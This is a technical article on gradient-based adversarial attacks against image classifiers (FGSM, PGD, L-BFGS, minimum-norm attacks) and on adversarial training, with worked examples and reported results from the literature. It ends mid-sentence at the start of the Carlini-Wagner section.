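# Gradient-following adversarial attacks and the use of their perturbations in training

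## Adversarial examples, input gradients and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so slightly that a person would not care, but that a trained machine-learning model gets wrong. The input is usually a photograph that a neural network labels correctly. An attacker shifts the brightness of each pixel by a few per cent at most, and the network labels the result as something unrelated, often with high confidence. The strongest general methods for finding such changes compute how the model's output responds to a small change in each pixel, then shift the pixels in the direction that makes a wrong label more likely. Developers can use the same calculation as a defence by generating altered images during training and teaching the model to label them correctly.

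Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a class they chose. The result was strange because random noise did much less harm. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though the digits were hardly readable. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size. Battista Biggio and others published gradient-based attacks on classifiers at about the same time. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a single gradient computation was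 often enough to find an adversarial example, and attributed this to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks.

### Logits, loss and two kinds of gradient

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values $x$ and gives each class a raw score, called a logit and written $z_i$ for class $i$. Its prediction is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. This loss is near zero when $p_y$ is close to 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches 0.

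The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. Suppose a model gives a picture of a cat the logits 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "ship". The margin is 2, the probability of "cat" is 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If an attacker alters the picture so that the logits become 1.5, 2 and 0, the margin is −0.5, the loss is 1.05 and the model predicts "dog". The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, and it passes somewhere between the two pictures.

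A correct prediction can have a higher cross-entropy loss than a wrong one. A three-class model that gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and the other two 0.30 each is right, with a loss of 0.92. If it gives the true class 0.48 and another class 0.52, it is wrong, but its loss is only 0.73. Cross-entropy is therefore a proxy for the attacker's goal of a negative margin, where another class scores higher than the true one, and some attacks optimize the margin directly.

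Training and attacking a model use the same loss. In training, the images stay fixed and the optimiser changes the model's weights $\theta$, taking small steps against the gradient: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$, where $\eta$ is the step size. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, to see how changing the image would affect the loss. This gradient has one entry for every pixel value. If an entry is positive, brightening that value slightly raises the loss; if it is negative, darkening it slightly does. Backpropagation, the standard layer-by-layer procedure, computes both gradients. In their lecture slides *Optimizing the Input*, Grosse and Ba also use input gradients to visualise what parts of a network respond to.

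### Norms, budgets and datasets

To call a change small one needs a measure of size, and the literature mostly uses three. Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, the list of changes to the pixel values. Take an image of three pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 255, and change them by +3, −4 and 0:

- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length: √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.
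- The L∞ norm is the largest single change: 4.

If the attacker had brightened all three pixels by 4, the L∞ norm would still be 4, but the L1 norm would be 12 and the L2 norm about 6.9. An L∞ limit allows small changes to every pixel at once, while an L1 limit allows a large change to a few pixels.

Papers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which makes one brightness level 1/255. Goodfellow and colleagues used this precision to motivate the L∞ norm. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so they argued that a classifier should not react to smaller changes. In practice, researchers allow larger changes. A budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker move every red, green and blue value in the image by up to 8 levels in either direction, about 3% of the range. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values. If all of them move by the full 8 levels, the L2 norm of the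 change is about 1.74.

Four image datasets recur in this work. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested published defences under the budgets below.

| Dataset | Contents | L∞ budget | L2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels, greyscale, 10 classes | 0.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour images of animals and vehicles, 32×32 pixels, 10 classes | 8/255 | 0.5 |
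| CIFAR-100 | Colour images of the same size, 100 classes | 8/255 | – |
| ImageNet | Larger photographs, 1,000 classes | 4/255 | 3 |

The MNIST budget looks very large beside the others, but the images are close to pure black and white, and a person can still read the perturbed digits. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker with an L∞ budget above 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could identify correctly.

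### The two attack problems

An attacker can fix the outcome and minimise the change, or fix the size of the change and do as much damage as possible. The first problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_i z_i(x+\delta)\neq y,\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d .$$

In words: find the smallest perturbation, measured in the chosen norm $p$, that makes the model wrong, while keeping all $d$ pixel values legal. A method for this is a minimum-norm attack. The second problem is

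$$\max_{\delta}\ L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d ,$$

and a method for it is a fixed-budget attack. Both also come in targeted versions, where the attacker demands one particular wrong class instead of accepting any.

A minimum-norm attack yields a distance for each image, which researchers summarise by the mean or median. A fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails on each image at one value of ε, which gives a success rate. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) observe in *AttackBench* that a success rate and a median distance can't be compared directly, and that for years papers reported one or the other.

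Finding the smallest change that causes misclassification is still closely linked to maximizing the loss within a fixed budget ε. Suppose the smallest successful changes for four images are 2, 5, 9 and 12 brightness levels. An ideal fixed-budget attack then fools the model on two of the four images with a budget of 8 levels, and on three with a budget of 10. Solving the first problem exactly would show, for every budget, whether misclassification is possible, while solving the second shows this only for the chosen ε, and only if the loss tracks error closely enough.

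### FGSM and PGD

The simplest fixed-budget attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each entry of the input gradient, raising or lowering each pixel value by ε to match. The attack requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. With ε = 0.25, it made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed MNIST digits.

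One step trusts the gradient at the starting image to hold across the whole budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big),$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any point that has strayed outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. (The steps go up the loss. "Descent" refers to the loss with its sign reversed.)

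For an L∞ budget, projection is clipping. For example, a pixel with value 100 and a budget of 8 levels must stay between 92 and 108. With steps of 2, if the gradient stays positive, the value reaches 108 after four steps, and projection returns it to 108 when the fifth step raises it to 110. If the gradient then changes sign, the value can decrease again, which is impossible in a single-step attack. A second clip keeps every value between 0 and 255. For an L2 budget, projection scales any perturbation longer than ε down to length ε without changing its direction, and the steps usually follow the gradient's direction instead of its signs.

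PGD often starts from a random point inside the budget, and an attacker can try many starting points and keep the best result. The number in a name like PGD-10 is the number of steps. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model against seven steps of 2 pixel levels (out of 255) with a budget of 8, and their MNIST model against 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

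All of this assumes white-box access, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. Most real attackers know less. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, defend the assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a defence should not depend on keeping its workings secret. The assumption makes a large difference to measured accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model classified 50.0% of images correctly under PGD-7 computed on its own gradients, and 64.2% when the perturbations came from a separately trained copy.

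### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training means training on perturbed inputs computed afresh against the model's current weights. Goodfellow and colleagues already did this with FGSM, giving equal weight to the loss on clean and on perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues put the idea in the form that most later work takes as its starting point:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

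The inner maximisation, in brackets, is the fixed-budget attack problem. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it uses the loss on the worst permitted version of each image, averaged over the data. If this worst-case loss were close to zero for every image, no attack within the budget could succeed.

In each step of adversarial training, the program draws a batch of images, freezes the weights and runs an attack on each image. It then computes the loss on the perturbed images with their original labels, takes the gradient with respect to the weights and updates them. Because the perturbations were computed for the old weights, the next step has to start the attack again. With seven attack steps and one weight update, each batch takes eight forward-and-backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. Single-step training uses one gradient step per perturbation and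 needs only two passes, which is why it has attracted interest as a substitute for multi-step training.

In adversarial training, the best perturbation depends on the weights, but the weight update treats it as a constant. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is continuously differentiable and the inner maximisation is exact. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for their networks, and rely instead on the observation that the loss on perturbed images fell consistently during training.

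### What robust accuracy measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker may perturb each image within a stated budget. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a budget of 8 levels, the same model's accuracy fell as the attacks got stronger, from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

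An attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. A successful perturbation proves that the model fails on that image, but a failed search doesn't prove that the model is robust there, since a better search might have succeeded. For large networks, checking every permitted perturbation is usually infeasible. Similarly, the distance found by a minimum-norm attack can be longer than the true shortest distance, but not shorter.

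Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make this upper bound harder to inflate by accident. It combines two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically (one maximises cross-entropy, the other a rescaled difference of logits), a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and a gradient-free random search called Square Attack. It counts an image as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy to 44.04% on a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues that had 87.14% clean accuracy.

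Occasionally a lower bound on robust accuracy is also available. One MNIST model in Croce and Hein's evaluation had a proof that at least 93.32% of test images were safe at ε = 0.3. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%, and AutoAttack lowered that to 93.96%, so the true figure lies between 93.32% and 93.96%. Most models have no such proof, so the gap between their measured and true robust accuracy is unknown.

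*RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark for defences, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test, and CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 became its most commonly reported setting. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that perturbations of this strength are unrealistic, because even simple detectors spot them almost perfectly, while other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly. They still defend testing with them because a model that can't resist small-norm changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, though a model that resists them may fail too.

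## Theory: why the gradient gives the shortest route to an error

Suppose that a classifier's logits are linear functions of the pixel values. The margin is then linear too, and a perturbation δ has the same effect on it whatever image the attacker starts from:

$$m(x+\delta)=m(x)+w\cdot\delta .$$

Here $w$ is the input gradient of the margin, with one weight per pixel value, and the dot product $w\cdot\delta$ is the sum of each change times its weight. The attacker reaches the decision boundary when $w\cdot\delta=-m(x)$. Many perturbations satisfy this equation, and a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest. Neural networks aren't linear, but a smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so the solution for linear models is a natural first guess for networks.

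### The shortest perturbation of a linear model

For the L2 norm, the dot product equals $\|w\|_2\|\delta\|_2\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between $w$ and $\delta$. A perturbation of a given length lowers the margin most when it points directly against $w$. The shortest perturbation that reduces the margin $m$ to zero therefore has length $m/\|w\|_2$.

An L∞ limit of ε lets every pixel value change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. The attacker therefore does best by changing each one by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin, which gives $\delta=-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w)$. This lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the L∞ distance to the boundary is $m/\|w\|_1$. An L1 limit instead restricts the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker should put the entire change into the pixel with the largest absolute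 weight.

Take a model with two pixels, weights (3, 4) and a margin of 10:

| Norm of the perturbation | Divisor | Shortest perturbation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | largest weight: 4 | (0, −2.5) | 2.5 |
| L2 | Euclidean length of the weights: 5 | (−1.2, −1.6) | 2 |
| L∞ | sum of the absolute weights: 7 | (−10/7, −10/7) | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 |

All three perturbations lower the margin by exactly 10. The divisor is always the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation, so it is $L_q$ for $L_p$, with $1/p+1/q=1$. By Hölder's inequality, $|w\cdot\delta|\le\|w\|_q\|\delta\|_p$, no perturbation that is smaller in the same norm can lower the margin by 10.

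With more than two classes, there is one boundary for each rival class. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) gives the L2 distance to each boundary as the gap between the two logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The smallest of these distances is the shortest route to an error. The nearest boundary may not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. If that class trails by 2 and the difference in weights has length 1, its boundary is 2 away. If a third class trails by 3 and the difference has length 3, its boundary is only 1 away.

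FGSM and PGD usually follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss instead of the margin. For two classes this makes no difference to the direction, because the loss always falls as the margin rises. For more classes, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{k\neq y}p_k\,\nabla_x(z_k-z_y),$$

a mixture of the directions towards all the wrong classes, weighted by their current probabilities. It is close to the shortest route only when one rival dominates or the rivals lie in similar directions.

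FGSM is exact on a two-class linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, and an FGSM step with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

The L2 and L∞ solutions can point in quite different directions. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) gives the cosine of the angle between them as $\|g\|_1/(\sqrt d\,\|g\|_2)$ for a gradient $g$ with $d$ entries. For the gradient (3, 4), the cosine is 0.99. If a gradient has many entries and they follow a bell curve centred on zero, it is about 0.80. If the whole gradient is concentrated in one of the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, it is 0.018, and the sign step is almost perpendicular to the L2 solution.

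### The cost of leaving the gradient direction

If the attacker moves at an angle θ to the best L2 direction, only the share cos θ of the movement lowers the margin. The length needed grows to

$$\frac{m}{\|w\|_2\cos\theta}.$$

A perturbation 30 degrees away from the best direction must be 15% longer to cause an error. At 60 degrees it must be twice as long, at 80 degrees almost six times as long, and at 90 degrees no length is enough. In the two-pixel example, changing only the first pixel gives a cosine of 3/5 with the best direction, so the attacker needs a change of 10/3 instead of 2.

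A direction moderately far from the gradient can therefore still cause errors. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried the average 3 minus the average 7 in MNIST, which requires no gradient. They chose its sign to push each digit towards the other class. This direction had a cosine of 0.55 with the weights of a linear classifier, so a perturbation along it should need to be about 1.8 times as long as one along the gradient to have the same effect. A perturbation of L2 length 4 lowered the linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, and a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network was more robust and still classified 76% of the perturbed digits correctly.

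An attacker has to move much farther to reach an error in a random direction than along the gradient. The squared cosines between a fixed vector and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the average squared cosine is $1/d$ and a typical cosine is about $1/\sqrt d$. For CIFAR-10, √3,072 is about 55, so the attacker typically has to move about 55 times as far in a random direction as along the gradient. The distance varies a lot between draws. Even if the attacker can move either way along the random line, half of all draws need more than 82 times the minimum distance, while about a third need less than 55 times.

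Fawzi and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers, but their bounds are wide. For two classes, their theorem says that a perturbation in a random direction must be between about $0.3\sqrt d$ and $33\sqrt d$ times as long as the shortest adversarial one to change the classification, with a probability of at least 70%. The scaling also fits an early experiment by Szegedy and colleagues on MNIST, where $d = 784$ and $\sqrt d = 28$. Noise about 17 times as large as the adversarial perturbations still left half of the digits correctly classified.

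A similar calculation shows what happens to an FGSM step when some of its signs are wrong. With all signs correct, the expected rise in the loss, to first order, is $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. Each flipped sign removes its pixel's contribution and then subtracts the same amount again. If the attacker flips a random fraction $f$ of the signs, the expected gain is

$$(1-2f)\,\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 .$$

On average, flipping a random quarter of the signs halves the gain, and flipping a random half eliminates it. The effect depends heavily on which signs are wrong. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, the smallest quarter by magnitude contributes only 5% of the L1 norm, so flipping their signs reduces the gain by 10%. The largest quarter contributes 52%, so flipping theirs turns the gain into a slight loss.

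### How many directions can work at once

An attacker allowed a larger perturbation than the minimum needed can move at a larger angle to the gradient and still cause an error, so many quite different perturbations may succeed on the same image. Tramèr and colleagues counted how many can be orthogonal, that is, at right angles to each other. They proved that at most $1/\alpha^2$ orthogonal unit vectors, and never more than $d$, can each have a cosine of at least α with the gradient.

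The proof uses the fact that the squared components of the gradient along orthogonal unit vectors can't add up to more than its squared length. If $k$ such vectors each have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the gradient, then $k\alpha^2\le 1$. We can reach this limit by rotating the axes until the gradient has equal positive components along $k$ of them and zero components along the rest, so that each of the $k$ axes has a cosine of $1/\sqrt k$ with it.

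On a linear model, an attacker with twice the minimum distance to spend therefore has up to 4 orthogonal directions, all at 60 degrees to the gradient. Five times the minimum allows 25. To raise the loss by γ with an L2 budget of ε, each direction needs a cosine of $\gamma/(\varepsilon\|g\|_2)$. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, but the lemma requires the form given here.)

In an appendix, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) extends the argument to L∞ perturbations in which every pixel moves by +ε or −ε. It constructs $k$ orthogonal sign patterns, each with a dot product of $d/\sqrt k$ with the gradient's signs. For $k=4$, each pattern matches three quarters of the gradient's signs, the same fraction as when a random quarter of the signs were flipped above.

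Tramèr and colleagues counted how many directions in such sets cause errors on real networks, using MNIST images and perturbations with an L2 length of 5. On a fully connected network, they found an average of 44.28 orthogonal directions per image, and over 200 for the most vulnerable images. An average of 24.87 of these directions also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the successful directions, scaled to the same length, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. Convolutional networks had fewer successful directions, 15.18 per image on average, and only 2.24 of those transferred.

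Fawzi and colleagues drew a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space and looked for the smallest successful perturbation inside it, which they call semi-random noise. A random subspace retains about $m/d$ of the gradient's squared length, so the distance to the boundary should grow by a factor of $\sqrt{d/m}$. An attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, or about 31 of CIFAR-10's 3,072, therefore needs a perturbation about ten times the minimum length.

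The prediction was accurate when Fawzi and colleagues tested it on four image classifiers, using 1,000 images for each and random subspaces as small as a hundredth of the full dimension. The average measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. This ratio varied more between images on the smaller networks, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for the MNIST network at the smallest subspace size and below 0.1 for the two ImageNet networks. They also confined one attack to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", moved and resized across a photograph. The theorem doesn't cover this subspace because it isn't random, but an imperceptible pattern of words still changed the label.

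For nonlinear classifiers, the theorem needs decision boundaries that are nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side without crossing it. Even for large subspaces, the ball's radius must be at least five times the distance from the image to the boundary, and this requirement grows in proportion to $d/m$. Because they couldn't check this directly in high dimensions, they plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three classifiers. The boundaries looked nearly flat in these slices, except where boundaries with different classes met. The slices and the accurate predictions suggest low curvature but don't prove that the condition holds.

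### What curvature changes

When the boundary is curved, the gradient at the starting image $x$ may not point toward the nearest point on the boundary. The shortest L2 perturbation $\delta^*$ is instead parallel to the gradient at $x+\delta^*$, the point where it reaches the boundary. If $\delta^*$ met the boundary at a slant, the attacker could move along the boundary to a point closer to $x$. The shortest perturbation therefore meets the boundary at a right angle, and the gradient there is also perpendicular to the boundary.

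For example, let an image have two pixel values $u$ and $v$, both initially zero, and a margin of $2-u-v^2$. The gradient at the start is (−1, 0), so the attacker increases $u$ and reaches the boundary at a distance of 2. The nearest boundary points are (0.5, 1.22) and (0.5, −1.22), at a distance of 1.32. The attacker's initial direction is off by 68 degrees because the boundary bends sharply around the starting point. Repeating the gradient step doesn't help, because the gradient's $v$ entry is zero as long as $v$ is exactly zero. A small random shift at the start avoids this problem, which is one reason to start PGD at a random point.

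*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) uses the right-angle condition to check attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network, the perturbations from DeepFool, an older attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear, often met the boundary at a slant, so they couldn't have been the shortest. The paper also cites a result that, for any chosen angle, the gradient at an image and the gradient at the nearest boundary point differ by less than that angle if the image is close enough to the boundary. The starting gradient is therefore most reliable for images near the boundary, which are also the easiest to attack.

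Fixed-budget attacks have a matching condition. Mehouachi and Jabari assume that the loss is convex within the budget, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. A convex function reaches its maximum over a ball on the ball's surface, so the best L2 perturbation uses the whole budget. It must also point along the gradient at its own end point:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x\ell(x+\delta)}{\|\nabla_x\ell(x+\delta)\|_2},$$

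where ℓ is the loss. The unknown δ appears on both sides, which makes this a fixed-point equation. An attacker can try to solve it by repetition: insert δ = 0 on the right, which gives the single-step L2 attack, then insert the result, and so on.

Mehouachi and Jabari state that the repetition converges when

$$K=\frac{2\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x^2\ell\|}{\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_2}<1 .$$

The numerator contains the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose norm limits how fast the gradient can change. The gradient must not change by more than half its own length between the centre of the ball and its edge. With a gradient of length 4, a Hessian norm of 1 and a budget of 1, K is 0.5. With a budget of 3, K is 1.5 and the guarantee no longer holds. The stated inequality compares each point only with the centre of the ball, but guaranteed convergence needs the same bound between any two points,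 so the curvature has to stay low throughout the ball.

If the gradient has the same direction at the start and after the first step, the first step already solves the equation. This is why gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between input gradients at two nearby points, matters so much for single-step attacks. Mehouachi and Jabari also derive the equation for other Lp norms, which is the basis of a training method, and they recover FGSM as p goes to infinity. When p is greater than 2, they must also assume that no entry of the gradient is close to zero, because a tiny entry can change sign between steps.

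Their evidence for convexity is a set of plots of the loss around a few CIFAR-10 training images, in which an upward curve appears within ten epochs (passes through the training data). There is also reason to expect local convexity in the many networks that use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the logits are exactly linear in the pixels, and the cross-entropy of linear logits is convex.

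Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, work out where many small gradient steps lead in this case, ignoring the limit on the perturbation's size. They split the gradient into components along the Hessian's eigenvectors, the directions in which curvature acts independently. If a component has size γ and curvature λ, an attack of total strength β moves along it by

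$$\frac{e^{\beta\lambda}-1}{\lambda}\,\gamma .$$

For small β, the displacement along each component is approximately βγ, so a weak attack stays nearly parallel to the starting gradient. For large β, the attack moves mainly along directions of high curvature. If two components have equal γ, but one has curvature 2 and the other has almost none, the attack moves 11% further along the curved direction than along the flat one at β = 0.1, and about 13 times as far at β = 2.

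Cheng and colleagues report a good match with real perturbations on sixteen ReLU networks. With the ReLU units fixed, each boundary between two classes is flat and all the curvature comes from the loss, so the result doesn't imply a curved decision boundary. In a two-class model, the direction of highest curvature is the gradient, and the attack never changes direction. With more classes, it changes direction because the probabilities that weight the wrong classes change as the attack proceeds.

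### The linearity argument and its critics

The gradient's advantage over other directions doesn't explain why the smallest change that causes an error is often too small for a person to see. Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which are infinitely rare among the real numbers yet close to every one of them, and suspected that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks caused them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the networks are too linear.

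Their argument starts from the sign step. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and an average absolute weight of $a$, a sign step of ε per input shifts the output by $\varepsilon a n$. With ε = 8/255 and an average weight of 0.05, ten inputs shift it by 0.016, while 3,072 inputs shift it by 4.8. No single pixel changes visibly, but the effects on the output add up. Designers also deliberately make networks behave linearly, using components such as ReLU units, because this makes training easier.

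Goodfellow and colleagues supported this with several experiments. When they moved an MNIST digit along its FGSM direction, the logits changed almost linearly, and the predictions were wrong over a wide, unbroken range rather than in scattered pockets. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit made for the deep network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the deep network and a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near learned centre points. FGSM fooled this less linear model on 55.4% of digits, but the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 79.3% for a linear softmax model.

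Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the model's ordinary output $w\cdot x$ also grows with the number of pixels, so the perturbation's relative effect stays the same. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, about fifty times as many, with a little added noise, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The L2 perturbation needed to misclassify 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but that is about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, so the extra pixels had not made the classifier easier to fool.

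This is a strong objection to the claim that dimension alone makes perturbations invisible. It applies most directly to enlarged images, where the new pixels repeat the information in the old ones and $w\cdot x$ grows as fast as the effect of a sign step. If the extra inputs carried weak or conflicting evidence, $w\cdot x$ would grow more slowly than that effect. Dimension still explains why random noise must be much larger to cause an error. By the $\sqrt d$ rule, a perturbation in a random direction must be about 28 times the minimum length on the small digits and 200 times on the large ones.

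Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100×100 image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise, and the shortest route to the boundary turns the entire right half grey, which a person would also find ambiguous. So linearity in high dimensions isn't sufficient to produce adversarial examples, contrary to the claim in Goodfellow and colleagues' introduction. The result is still consistent with their more cautious statement that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs.

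Tanay and Griffin offer an alternative to the linear explanation. They propose that boundaries lie close to the data because they are tilted. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can put large weights on the low-variation directions without affecting its accuracy, but an attacker can move an image along them. If the two-pixel example gains a third pixel that is zero in every image and has a weight of 12, all margins stay the same. The weight vector's length rises from 5 to 13, however, so the L2 distance to the boundary falls from 2 to 0.77. Tanay and Griffin link strong tilting to overfitting and find that regularisation, which penalises complex solutions during training, reduces tilting in linear classifiers.

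The two accounts give different reasons why the gradient is so large compared with the margin. In both, the gradient gives the shortest route to an error on a linear model, and tilting makes following it even more effective.

A different criticism disputes the assumption that networks are linear near an image. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traces the straight line from an image to its FGSM example and finds that it crosses many regions, usually more than a line in a random direction does. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

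A ReLU network is not exactly linear along a path that crosses many linear regions, but an attack only needs the gradient to keep pointing roughly the right way. The gradient can do this if its small changes at each crossing largely cancel out. Tramèr and colleagues have evidence that this happens in practice. On one MNIST network, they searched for adversarial perturbations of L2 length up to 5 that stayed within the image's own linear region. They found none for any image they tested, although FGSM succeeded on every one. On a network with smooth units in place of ReLUs, they also took the Hessian into account, and the best perturbation was still almost parallel to the gradient. Both tests used small networks with ordinary training, and single-step adversarial training can produce networks whose gradients change direction much faster.

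## How minimum-norm attacks work

Gradient descent can't solve the minimum-norm problem directly. The quantity to minimise is the size of the perturbation, and following its gradient only leads back to the original image. The requirement that the model be wrong provides no useful gradient to counter this, because the predicted class stays constant until the image reaches the decision boundary, where it jumps. Its derivative is zero away from the boundary and undefined on it.

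The margin does have a useful gradient, so every attack below uses the margin or a loss in place of the predicted class. Misclassification is still a hard constraint to enforce. PGD enforces its size limit by projection, because the nearest point in a ball of radius ε has a simple formula. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann et al., 2018) points out that no simple projection can enforce misclassification. Such a projection would have to find the nearest misclassified image, which is the original problem. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes this problem as NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Attacks on large networks therefore look for approximate solutions.

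A curved example with two pixel values shows how the approximations differ. Let the margin be

$$f(x_1,x_2)=4-x_1^2-2x_2,$$

and let the image be (1, 0), where the margin is 3. (The example ignores the limits on pixel values.) The gradient there is (−2, −2), so the attacker lowers the margin fastest by raising both values equally. Moving in that direction until the margin reaches zero takes a perturbation of (0.646, 0.646), with a length of 0.913. The shortest perturbation is about (0.769, 0.435), with a length of 0.884. At its end point the gradient is (−3.54, −2), which is parallel to the perturbation, as the right-angle condition requires. The starting gradient is 15.5 degrees off.

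### L-BFGS with a penalty

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty. For a chosen wrong class $t$, they minimised

$$c\,\|\delta\|_2+L(x+\delta,t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d ,$$

where $L$ is the loss for class $t$, which falls as the model moves towards that class. L-BFGS estimates the curvature of this function from recent gradients, and a box-constrained version keeps the pixel values legal. The constant $c$ sets the price of distance. If it is too high, the optimiser stops before the model makes an error. If it is too low, the optimiser goes further than necessary. An outer search therefore repeats the whole optimisation for different values of $c$ and keeps the closest adversarial example. (The paper asks for the minimum successful $c$, but since $c$ multiplies the norm, the closest example comes from the largest.)

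In the curved example, suppose the model has two classes and the attack uses cross-entropy loss with a penalty on the squared length of the perturbation. With $c=2$, the optimiser stops at a length of 0.65, while the prediction is still correct. With $c=1$, it stops beyond the boundary, at 0.93. With $c=1.15$, it finds the shortest perturbation, which has length 0.884.

The method is exact for convex losses, which neural networks generally don't have, but it still found very small changes. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or less than two brightness levels. The main obstacle was the amount of computation it needed, which made training on such examples impractical at the time, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted.

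### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the penalty and changed the loss, the treatment of pixel limits and the optimiser. They wanted a stronger test of defensive distillation, a defence that their attacks went on to defeat. Their L2 attack minimises

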